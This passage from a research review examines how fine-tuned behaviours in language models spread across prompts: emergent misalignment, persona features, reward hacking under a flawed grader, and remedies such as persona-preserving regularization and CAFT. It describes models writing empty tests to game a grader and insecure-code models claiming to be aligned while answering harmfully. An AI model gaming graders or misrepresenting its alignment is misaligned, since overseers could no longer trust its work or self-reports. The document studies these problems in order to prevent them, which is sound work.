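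Behaviors were narrower when the training prompt was farther from the default. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviors, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The paper's abstract calls this distance a similarity.) The rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, which may mean that a few very unusual prompts account for part of the result. Each correlation was calculated from only 15 prompts, and the strength varied between behaviors. Zhao and colleagues sensibly recommend using the distance to rank prompts, not to forecast how often a behavior will appear.

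The distance may just measure how easily the model can tell a prompt from its usual input, rather than a difference in persona. A string of random text, for example, is easy to recognize but doesn't describe a character. A prompt that is easy to recognize would be a good cue for a behavior, as LaTeX was in Tülu 3's data, so the correlation could arise without any hierarchy of personas.

### Which tokens carry the behavior

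Zhao and colleagues used *activation patching* to look for the shared and local parts inside the models. This method replaces some of a model's activations during a run to see which ones matter. In a chat model's input, a short header marks the start of the assistant's reply and is the same in every conversation, while the system prompt varies.

The researchers ran each fine-tuned model under its training prompt but replaced its activations at one layer with those of the original model. They did this either at the system prompt and the header of the user's message, or at the assistant header. If the behavior became rarer, the replaced activations had been helping to produce it.

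In models that mentioned goblins mainly under their training prompt, patching the system prompt greatly reduced goblin mentions, while patching the assistant header had little effect. The model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", which mentioned goblins under many prompts, showed the reverse. For reward hacking, the assistant header mattered more in most models, but the system prompt mattered more as the behavior became narrower. These results make sense because the assistant header appears in every conversation, so a behavior that depends on it should too. But a single patch removed only part of the behavior. In one model that hacked broadly, patching the header at layer 16 lowered the hacking rate from 72% to 46%.

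OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, which studies GPT-4o with a different method, also points to the assistant header. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that become less active after training on bad advice. The feature with the largest drop is most active at the last token of the assistant header. Strengthening this feature brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with almost no incoherent replies. The header therefore seems to carry information about what kind of assistant is about to reply.

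### Moving a prompt closer to the default

A correlation can't establish that distance from the default affects breadth, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance. In one experiment, they taught a model one behavior with no system prompt, then a second behavior under a system prompt. Training on goblins first moved the later prompts' persona vectors closer to the default. Averaged over three prompts, the second behavior was also less narrow in every pairing. For example, the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points when goblin training came first.

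Narrowness fell most when both stages taught the same behavior, but these reductions are partly misleading. Without an earlier stage, goblin training under a new prompt produced goblins in 63.8% of replies under that prompt and 0.4% elsewhere. With an earlier stage of goblin training, narrowness fell to 4.8 points, mostly because the rate elsewhere was already 46.4% before the second stage began. The second stage raised that rate to 68.0%. This increase of about 22 points is better evidence that the first stage helped the second generalize, because the same training had almost no effect elsewhere without the first stage.

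In a more direct test, the researchers trained a model under one prompt to write what it would have written with no system prompt. They used 8,000 passages of web text for this, so the training had nothing to do with the behaviors they taught afterward. The results for the playful-mentor prompt were:

| Earlier training | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: sycophancy | Narrowness: reward hacking |
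|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor matched to amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Echo persona matched to amnesiac (control) | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching a prompt to the default reduced narrowness in all nine combinations of prompt and behavior the researchers tried, but the effect varied a lot in size. Here the distance fell by 94%, while the narrowness of the goblin habit fell by only 17%. Sycophancy became less narrow even in the control, where the distance hardly changed, so nearly half of its drop may come from extra training of any kind. The clearest result is for reward hacking, whose narrowness disappeared after matching and rose in the control.

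These experiments show that the relation between a prompt and the model's default behavior matters, but the results can be explained without the idea of a persona. A model trained to write the same text with or without a prompt has learned to ignore the prompt, so a behavior trained later can't easily become tied to that prompt.

### Keeping the default persona fixed

If behaviors spread by changing the default persona, then holding that persona fixed should keep them local. Zhao and colleagues tried this with *persona-preserving regularization*, which adds a KL penalty computed without a system prompt:

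loss = task loss under the training prompt + KL(original model ‖ fine-tuned model), with no system prompt

This penalty mostly confined the misalignment caused by training on risky financial advice to the training prompts. Without it, the models were misaligned 28–49% of the time under other prompts.

It also worked when the training prompt was the ordinary "You are a helpful assistant". In Qwen3-4B, the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. Reward hacking under other prompts fell from 69.5% to 10.7% in Qwen3-4B and from 87.1% to 24.5% in Llama, where the confinement was far from complete.

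This is probably the best evidence for the Persona Hierarchy Model. The penalty applied only to inputs without a system prompt, but it also protected the model's behavior under system prompts that weren't used in training, such as one describing a world-weary detective. Some part of the model's behavior must be common to these prompts, whether or not we call it a persona.

The researchers then tried the method in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a flawed grader, which gave full marks if a test function ran without an error. The model could write this function itself, so an empty one was enough. They tested the trained models under four system prompts, including one that forbade reward hacking:

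| Training | Reward hacking, range over prompts | Accuracy, range over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37.3–43.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.8–54.7% | 43.3–45.4% |
| With a standard KL penalty | 0% | 38.9–42.0% |
| With persona-preserving regularization | 0–0.2% | 42.7–45.1% |

Both penalties stopped the hacking, but only persona-preserving regularization kept most of the gain in accuracy. The difference in accuracy is less certain than the drop in hacking, because it is a few points on 150 problems, averaged over three training runs. With an inoculation prompt, which openly asks for the hack during training, hacking rates were still 23–45%.

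In reinforcement learning, persona-preserving regularization stopped the hacking even under the training prompt, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it had left the trained behavior intact under that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning can reward an exploit only after the model tries it, and the regularization makes such attempts rarer. If so, the model never learned to hack. Preventing that learning is useful to a developer, but it is weaker evidence about how to confine a behavior that a model has learned.

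All these experiments use a fixed system prompt to define the context. A long document or several turns of conversation can also set a context, but no one has yet tried the method on those.

### Persona features

A broader account uses personas to explain why training on one subject can change a model's behavior on others. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people and characters. A reckless or malicious character would probably give bad advice about cars, so training on such advice makes the model more likely to act like that character, including on other subjects. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) recommends asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person might behave elsewhere.

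Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this account in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and separately on insecure code. Every incorrect dataset produced broad misalignment. For example, when a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

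The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the models' activations on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features (out of 2.1 million) whose activity had risen most and tested each by steering. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they called the toxic persona feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Most of the other strong features concerned sarcasm or fiction.

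Steering the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona feature produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it reduced their misalignment. The change in the feature's activity perfectly separated the aligned fine-tuned models from the misaligned ones. The activity rose when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, while models still scored 0% on the usual misalignment test.

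Results from reinforcement learning are consistent with this. A reward provides much less information than a written example, but rewarding bad advice also led to broad misalignment, which suggests that training strengthened something the model already represented. The written reasoning of some of these models referred to a "bad boy persona".

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In the other three models, randomly chosen features almost never caused misalignment, so the misalignment isn't just a side effect of steering. However, only about a fifth of the features that seemed relevant caused misalignment, and a larger rise in a feature during fine-tuning did not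 mean a stronger effect.

The researchers also found web documents that strongly activated the effective features, many of them stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. The difference may be that a story about a villain gives no reason to expect the assistant to act like one.

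Steering shows that a feature can cause misalignment, but fine-tuning might cause it by another route. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this by removing persona directions during training. Nadaf found these directions before any harmful fine-tuning, by running Qwen2.5-14B on identical replies under system prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and comparing the activations. Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behavior, so the result shows that this training depended on them but doesn't show that they made the behavior spread.

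### Character in the training data

If personas drive the spread, training data that show a bad character should do more damage than data that only contain errors. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, using questions about health, careers and car maintenance. GPT-5 answered the questions as an evil assistant, a sycophantic one, or a "hallucinating" one that confidently made up facts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on these answers, and on ordinary incorrect advice for comparison.

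Training on the evil answers caused much more misalignment than training on incorrect advice, which caused almost none. The evil answers also barely changed the models' scores on a general knowledge test, while incorrect advice lowered them, so damage to the models' abilities doesn't explain the misalignment. Traits learned on one subject also appeared on the others, although the evil trait was weaker there than sycophancy or fabrication.

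The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the prompt for the evil answers demanded open malice, which made those examples more harmful as well as more revealing of character. Incorrect advice can also cause more misalignment than it did here. When Vetter and colleagues trained the same Llama model on subtly harmful advice, it gave misaligned answers 23–27% of the time, though they used different data and a different scoring method. Su and colleagues also describe their evidence from the models' activations as correlational.

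### Is broad misalignment a change of persona?

Li and colleagues argue that it isn't, at least not a general change to an evil persona. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with original models that had either an evil system prompt or eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts whose activations were closer to those of the training data, and so had strong negative correlations between distance and harmfulness. If fine-tuning had simply given them an evil persona, the prompted models might be expected to show the same pattern:

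| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Evil system prompt | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |
| Average | −0.745 | −0.082 | +0.429 |

The average correlation for the evil system prompt is close to zero, but it varies widely between models. In Olmo, the prompted and fine-tuned models had nearly the same correlation, while in Gemma the correlations had opposite signs. The results show that prompting and fine-tuning often produce different patterns, but they don't rule out the distance pattern in prompted personas.

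Insecure code may also be a poor choice for testing the persona account. Wang and colleagues found that it led to a different mix of bad behaviors than incorrect advice did. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each of six harmful datasets. They then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned AI 96–100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, legal advice or security advice always chose the aligned one, even though they gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to 65%, 92% and 97% of the test questions, respectively.

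The same split appeared when the models had to pick out their own answers. The insecure-code model recognized its harmless answers 97% of the time but its harmful ones only 14% of the time. These results count against the idea that a single evil persona is behind all emergent misalignment. Defenders of that idea could reply that a deceitful character would also claim to be aligned, but then the idea can't predict whether a model will describe itself as aligned or misaligned.

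*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) suggests that harmful fine-tuning may also weaken a model's ability to keep characters distinct. Costa and Vicente asked models to answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters. GPT-4o gave the highest or lowest possible rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Much of the increase therefore came from fine-tuning on code of any kind, although insecure code made it larger.

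They also found that original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when playing toxic characters, while most models fine-tuned on insecure code rated both highly when answering as themselves. This supports Li and colleagues' point that a model told to play a villain is a poor guide to what fine-tuning produces.

The distance account describes which prompts bring out the harmful behavior, and the persona account helps explain what kind of behavior appears. The two are compatible because a persona feature can be more active on some prompts than on others. They would conflict only if the persona account meant that a fine-tuned model becomes equally evil on every prompt. There is good causal evidence that harmful fine-tuning strengthens features the model already had for bad characters, but only weak evidence that the model switches completely to one evil persona.

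The Persona Hierarchy Model doesn't depend on this dispute's outcome, since it concerns transfer between system prompts and applies to goblins as much as to harm. For emergent misalignment, a useful test would be to measure the toxic persona feature's activity on each of Li and colleagues' prompts after fine-tuning. If the activity falls as the prompts get further from the training data, the two accounts are compatible. If it stays constant while harmful answers become rarer, the feature can't explain where the behavior spreads.

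## Distance and direction in the model's internal representations

A model fine-tuned on harmful data is usually more harmful on some prompts than on others. Li and colleagues found that the model's activations before fine-tuning predict fairly well which prompts these will be. They hypothesize that a behavior spreads most readily to prompts that the model already represents similarly to the training prompts.

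### The distance predictor

The procedure for a given dataset and test prompt is:

1. Run the untuned model on all the training prompts and record its activation at the last token of each, in one of the middle layers.
2. Average these activations. The result, *c*, is the centroid of the training data.
3. Run the untuned model on the test prompt *x*, record its activation *h*(*x*) in the same place, and compute the cosine distance to the centroid:

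distance(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), c)

4. Fine-tune the model, let it answer the test prompt, and have a judge model score the answer's harmfulness from 0 to 100.

The first three steps give the prediction, and the fourth checks it. The distance doesn't depend on the training replies, so a dataset that paired the same coding requests with secure code would have the same centroid as the insecure-code dataset, even though it causes no similar misalignment. The distance can therefore indicate only where a change would appear, not whether training will cause one.

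Li and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and dataset. The models had 14 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families. The datasets were insecure code and bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports. The 822 test prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat models. To make sure a harmful answer was possible, the researchers gave 2,000 prompts to a small Qwen model with an evil system prompt and kept those whose answers scored above 50.

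In all 12 cases, the fine-tuned model tended to be less harmful on prompts farther from the centroid. The Spearman rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 for the fine-tuned models and −0.07 for the original models on the same prompts, so the relation came from the fine-tuning. The original models' answers also varied in harmfulness, sometimes by more than 20 points, so the near-zero correlation doesn't just reflect a lack of variation.

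### How strong the relation is

The figure of −0.73 does not describe single prompts. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and correlated the group averages. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual prompts, which makes a correlation look stronger. If the relation is a straight line and all prompts are equally noisy, then for groups of *n* prompts:

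(group correlation)² = r² / [r² + (1 − r²)/n]

Here *r* is the correlation for single prompts. With *n* = 20, a single-prompt correlation of −0.22 becomes −0.71, close to the average Pearson (straight-line) correlation of −0.72 that Li and colleagues report. Distance might therefore explain only about 5% of the variation between individual prompts. However, grouping can't create a consistent trend where none exists, and the original models' scores were grouped the same way.

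The researchers also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each model. Choosing the best of several dozen layers exaggerates the result, although the correlation was negative across many layers. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with human scores, but this is a smaller problem because random errors would weaken the relation with distance rather than create it.

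Open-endedness is a more serious problem. A request for advice leaves much more room for a harmful answer than a request to translate a sentence. Prompts that GPT-5.4 rated as more open-ended tended to be closer to the medical, financial and sports datasets, so for these three, distance may partly reflect how easily a prompt can be answered harmfully. The insecure-code dataset showed no such strong link, yet models fine-tuned on it still followed the distance pattern, so it provides the best evidence that distance itself matters. Comparing equally open-ended prompts would help settle the question for the other three.

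The result can also depend on how distance is measured. For Gemma trained on insecure code, the result had opposite signs under straight-line distance and cosine distance. Gemma's activations differed greatly in length but hardly in angle (their cosines with the centroid were all between 0.95 and 0.99), so straight-line distance mostly measured differences in length. A developer using the method before fine-tuning would have to choose a layer and a distance measure without harmfulness scores to guide the choice.

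### Why nearby prompts change together

Fine-tuning applies the same weight change to every input. If a layer turns an activation *h* into *hW*, then changing the weights by Δ*W* shifts the output by *h*Δ*W*, so prompts with similar activations get similar shifts. Bakman and colleagues use this argument to explain how a preference for one sex carried over from livestock to people. They tested it by adding the training prompts' average shift to the original model's activations on the test questions. This produced significantly more misaligned answers than adding a random vector did, so the shift alone can cause some of the behavior.

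Zhang and colleagues examined these shifts prompt by prompt in two Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters, trained on risky financial advice or insecure code. They first found the 128 directions along which the training prompts' activations varied most in the original model. They then measured how much of each test prompt's activation lay within those directions:

overlap = length of the part within the 128 directions / length of the whole activation

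Both lengths are measured from the average training activation. Test prompts with more overlap shifted more like the training prompts during fine-tuning. Halfway through the network, a curve based on the overlap explained an average of 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, while overlap with random directions explained 3%. At the last layer, the curve based on the overlap explained only 26%.

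A similar shift in activations does not necessarily produce a harmful answer, because a model also learns the tone, length and subject of the training replies. This may be one reason overlap predicts changes in activations much better than distance predicts harm.

### Predicting scores for individual questions

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict harmlessness scores directly. They projected the original model's activation for each test question onto 150 random directions and squared the results. They gave these 150 numbers to a lasso, a form of linear regression that sets the less useful coefficients to zero. The lasso learned from the fine-tuned model's scores on some questions and predicted its scores on the rest:

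| Fine-tuning data | Test questions | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 1,414 general questions | 39–44% |
| Risky financial advice | 320 questions on harmful subjects | 46–52% |
| Insecure code | 320 questions on harmful subjects | 22–38% |

The typical error was about 16–21 points out of 100, compared with about 24–26 points when guessing the average every time. The ranges cover activations taken from the last token or averaged over the prompt, in either the instruction-trained model or the pretrained model it was trained from.

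These results are for individual questions, although averaging 50 or 100 replies per question removed much of the noise. But the lasso can't make a prediction until someone has fine-tuned the model and scored its answers to hundreds of questions. It also receives no information about the training data, so it may have learned only which questions are easy to answer harmfully, whatever the dataset. The raw pretrained model's scores on the questions had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the fine-tuned models' scores, which supports this explanation. Fitting the lasso to the finance model and testing it on the insecure-code model would show how much of its success is specific to the dataset.

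The learning-rate schedule made little difference. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on the financial advice with learning rates that declined smoothly, restarted or rose and fell in cycles. With at least 200 test questions, a run scored at most about 4 points out of 100 higher on alignment than another run with a higher training loss. The gap reached 16–17 points on a set of 24 questions, but chance differences are larger on such a small set.

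### Paraphrases and random tokens

Distance is a weaker predictor when the test prompts all mean nearly the same thing. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard misalignment questions and sampled 30 answers to each of 200 altered prompts. The additions barely changed the meaning, but the average harmfulness of the answers to a question varied by 52 to 74 points between versions, depending on the model. A behavior that seems tied to the concept of harm can therefore also depend heavily on surface features, and a test that uses only one wording of each question could easily miss this dependence.

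The distance to the centroid predicted almost none of this variation, and it did little better for 100 paraphrases of the questions. One likely reason is that distance does not capture direction. Two versions of a question can be equally far from the centroid but in different directions, and only one of those directions may lead to harmful answers. Large differences in distance could outweigh this problem among very different prompts, but two versions of the same question differ too little in meaning for that. Li and colleagues do not identify the exact cause.

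They had more success with a direction fitted to the harmfulness scores. For each of the 822 Chatbot Arena prompts, they took the original model's activation *x*, averaged over the response tokens, and the fine-tuned model's harmfulness score *y*. They then looked for the vector *v* that minimizes:

average of [(x − c) · v − y]² + α|v|²

This is ridge regression. The first term makes (*x* − *c*) · *v* close to the observed score, and the second discourages large values of *v*, which helps to prevent overfitting. For a new prompt, (*x* − *c*) · *v* is the prediction. The researchers compared it with the distance and with an ordinary misalignment direction extracted from the fine-tuned model:

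| Model and training data | Change to the prompt | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Random tokens | −0.06 | +0.34 | +0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Paraphrase | −0.23 | +0.24 | +0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.12 | +0.69 | +0.75 |
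| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.33 |

The figures are rank correlations with harmfulness. A good predictor would be strongly negative in the distance column and strongly positive in the other two. The fitted direction was best in every row, even though the researchers fitted it to unaltered prompts on other subjects. These correlations also come from grouped prompts, so the values for paraphrases are modest. Like the lasso, the fitted direction requires harmfulness scores from an already fine-tuned model.

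### Is there one misalignment direction?

If every harmful dataset pushed a model in the same direction, a developer could watch for movement in that direction whatever the training data. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found evidence of a shared direction in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They extracted misalignment directions from models trained on different datasets of bad advice, and the cosine similarities between them were mostly above 0.8. They could also use a direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another.

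Li and colleagues found such agreement only between datasets in a conversational format. Comparisons with code gave lower values, such as +0.18 between financial advice and insecure code in Olmo, and −0.12 between medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code in Qwen.

They also tested whether the directions were interchangeable in Olmo trained on bad medical advice. Ablating a direction *v* of length 1 means removing the part of each activation that lies along it:

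h′ = h − (h · v)v

Ablating the model's own misalignment direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while ablating the direction from insecure code raised it to 15.3%. This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. However, the published comparison covers one model and one layer and has no random direction as a control, so it doesn't explain the increase.

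Something besides format must affect whether directions converge. The three datasets of Bakman and colleagues all consist of ordinary questions and answers, yet their misalignment directions were nearly perpendicular. So these three datasets caused separate, local kinds of misalignment, while the datasets that shared a direction caused broad misalignment.

More detailed evidence supports convergence among advice datasets. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked the attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations along the copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. Restoring the original outputs of each copy's top five heads reduced misaligned answers:

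| Training data | Unmodified copy | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The final test used only nine prompts. The agreement between the copies may also be partly artificial, because the researchers calculated all three directions from the same pairs of replies, which the medical model had written. They didn't include a model trained on code.

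Nadaf did include code, but looked for shared structure in the original model. The persona directions described earlier came from four domains, four from each. The average overlap between domains was 0.51, where 1 is complete overlap and random directions would give 0.0008. Code overlapped with the other domains about as much as they did with each other. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, because a model may represent recklessness similarly in code and in advice before fine-tuning, while training on insecure code changes other things as well. A direction calculated from replies also captures differences in their style and content, and Nadaf avoided this by keeping the text the same.

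The training method may matter too. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. With LoRA, the model moved toward the misalignment direction and gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time. With full fine-tuning, it moved slightly away from the direction and the rate was 0.3%. Yet full fine-tuning on bad medical advice caused broad misalignment. They suggest that strengthening an existing persona is an easy way to lower the loss when training can make only limited changes, but that full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn an unfamiliar task, such as writing insecure code, without strengthening the persona. This can't be a general rule, because Li and colleagues found a good deal of harm in four other models after full fine-tuning on insecure code.

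On the whole, the evidence supports a direction shared by datasets of bad advice, and perhaps a broader set of persona directions behind it, but not a single direction for all harmful fine-tuning.

### Similarity between values

Misalignment is an unusual case, and a predictor of breadth should also work for other behaviors. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained four base models on one value at a time, using both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They then measured how each training run changed the model's support for the other values in scenarios where two values conflict. They measured increases as the share of room filled, as defined earlier.

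To predict these changes, the researchers had the untrained model write replies that supported or opposed each value. They took the difference in average activations between the two kinds of reply as the value's direction. If two values have similar directions, training on one should increase support for the other.

Across all pairs of values, the best activation-based methods predicted the measured changes moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.45. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05, so it is almost useless for predicting whether one value will spread to another. Comparing the text of the example replies gave a correlation between these two, so part of the gain comes from using examples of behavior instead of definitions.

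This is a stricter test than those on misalignment, because the predictions used neither the fine-tuning data nor any scores from the fine-tuned models, and the researchers did not average over groups. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, while training on value A may affect B more than training on B affects A. This limitation matters little here, since a perfect symmetric predictor would have reached 0.89, so most of the remaining error must have other causes.

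### Removing a concept during training

Correlations can't establish that a model uses a direction to generalize. A stronger test is to remove the direction during fine-tuning and see whether the behavior spreads differently. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* introduces a method for this, known as CAFT:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and find the main directions in which its activations have changed. (Features from a sparse autoencoder can serve instead.)
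2. Read the texts that score highest or lowest on each direction, and select those that represent an unwanted concept, such as crime or violence.
3. Fine-tune the original model again while ablating the selected directions.
4. Use the resulting model normally, without any ablation.

CAFT leaves the training data unchanged and needs no examples of the unwanted behavior on other subjects. On insecure code, it reduced misalignment by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 in Mistral-Small-24B, while both models still learned to write insecure code. The paper's summary gives a factor of 10. Training on fewer examples left the models much more misaligned than CAFT did at the same level of insecure coding, so CAFT doesn't work just by weakening the training. Ablating directions a researcher had selected also worked better than ablating random ones.

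Two other experiments relate more closely to surface features and abstract concepts. In one, models chose a pronoun to complete a sentence, and the grammatically correct pronoun always matched a gender stereotype about the person's profession in training. In the other, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions on different topics, and the model had to learn to ignore one of them. In both tasks, either cue was enough to find the right answer in training. When the researchers reversed the link between the cues, normally trained models mostly followed the wrong one. Ablating the directions for the unwanted cue during training led models to learn a different rule from the same examples, and raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. The method failed when the two questions concerned closely related points of grammar, because the researchers couldn't find separate directions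 for them.

How CAFT prevents misalignment is less clear. Ablation sets the activation along a direction to zero, but zero isn't necessarily neutral. Suppose ordinary text averages −3 along a misalignment direction and harmful text averages 0. Ablation would then set every activation along that direction to the harmful average. This would already make the model more likely to produce the harmful replies, so training would change it less. A related method, preventative steering, does this deliberately by adding the unwanted direction during training and leaving it out afterward.

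The CAFT paper separates these effects by ablating only the activations or only the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. In one of the two models tested, ablating only the activations worked nearly as well as the full method. In the other, it had no effect, but ablating only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. CAFT can evidently work in at least two ways, and it isn't yet possible to predict which will apply.

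Drake and Eberstadt found that steering a model away from a misalignment direction during training can make it more misaligned. Ablating the direction in a finished model reduced its misalignment from 21% to 10%. But when they steered a model away from that direction while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. Steering with random directions caused no increase. The training presumably compensated for the steering, and the compensation remained once the steering stopped.

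Ablation can also remove something the model needs for the task. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue for stopping a model from relying more on a concept without deleting the concept. Their method, GRASP, starts with an ordinary LoRA run and finds the strongest pattern in the change to each weight matrix. It then restarts the training and subtracts that pattern from every gradient. Nobody has to name the unwanted concept in advance. The method assumes that the unwanted trait is much the same in every example while the task varies, so that the strongest pattern comes from the trait. If the task is very simple, GRASP might stop the model from learning the task instead.

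GRASP removed all measured misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and kept 98% of the improvement on the task. In a much smaller model, it cut misalignment from bad medical advice to about a fifth. In a third test, training on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit made a model more right-leaning on unrelated political topics, and GRASP more than halved this shift.

When Nadaf used gradients to block weight changes along the persona directions, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block, even though removing the same directions from the activations had prevented it completely. Nadaf's method may have failed where Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' succeeded because Nadaf took the directions from the original model's activations, while Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took theirs from the weight changes made during fine-tuning.

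## Overlap between gradients

Fine-tuning a model on a few examples changes weights that the model uses for all its answers, so its answers to other prompts can change too. How much they change depends on the *gradients* of the outputs involved. An output's gradient lists how much that output would change for a small change in each weight.

### An example with two features

Take a linear model whose inputs have two features, "asks for advice" and "is medical", each either 1 or 0. A medical question is (1, 1), a mortgage question is (1, 0) and a passage from a medical textbook is (0, 1). The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Suppose that training must raise the output by 1 on medical questions. Any changes to the two weights that add up to 1 will do this:

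| Change to the weights | Size of the change | Medical question | Mortgage question | Textbook passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The first change is the smallest, and it is the one that gradient descent finds. In a linear model, the gradient of the output is the input itself, so each training step on (1, 1) adds the same amount to both weights. The second change fits the data equally well and leaves mortgage advice alone, but it is about 41% larger. (The next section covers measurements of this cost in language models.)

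Gradient descent would find the second change if the training data also included a mortgage question whose output had to stay the same, because only (0, 1) satisfies both requirements.

A language model is not linear in its inputs, but its outputs are roughly linear in its weights when the weights change only slightly. The gradient then plays the part that the features played above. Write *g*(*x*) for the gradient at input *x*, *f*(*x*) for the output, *y* for the desired output and η for the learning rate. With a squared loss, one training step on *x* changes the output at another input *x*′ by approximately:

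η × (y − f(x)) × g(x) · g(x′)

The step moves the output at *x*′ the same way as the output at *x* if the two gradients point in similar directions, and has no immediate effect on the output at *x*′ if they are perpendicular. Researchers call the dot product *g*(*x*) · *g*(*x*′) the neural tangent kernel.

### The spillover theorem

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that fine-tuning on a few examples must sometimes change outputs elsewhere. Their result uses five quantities, given here for a model with one output:

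- The *Jacobian* J(x) is the gradient at *x*, written as a row of numbers. Stacking the rows for all the fine-tuning examples gives the matrix J(S).
- The *fine-tuning tangent space* contains every weight change that is a weighted sum of the rows of J(S), computed before fine-tuning.
- The *evaluation kernel* K is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the inputs used for testing. For a small weight change *v*, the number vᵀKv is roughly the average squared change in the outputs on those inputs.
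- The *tangent-space overlap* γ measures how much the two sets of inputs depend on the same weight changes. Its square is the smallest value of vᵀKv for any *v* of length 1 in the fine-tuning tangent space.
- *Spillover* is half the average squared change in the outputs on the test inputs after fine-tuning.

The theorem gives a lower bound:

spillover ≥ c × (γ|r| / σ)²

Here *r* lists the gaps between the desired and original outputs on the fine-tuning examples, *c* is a positive constant, and σ is the most that the outputs on those examples can change per unit of weight change. In words, if every weight change that training can make also affects the test inputs, fitting the examples must change the answers on the test inputs. The guaranteed change grows with the overlap and with the size of the requested change.

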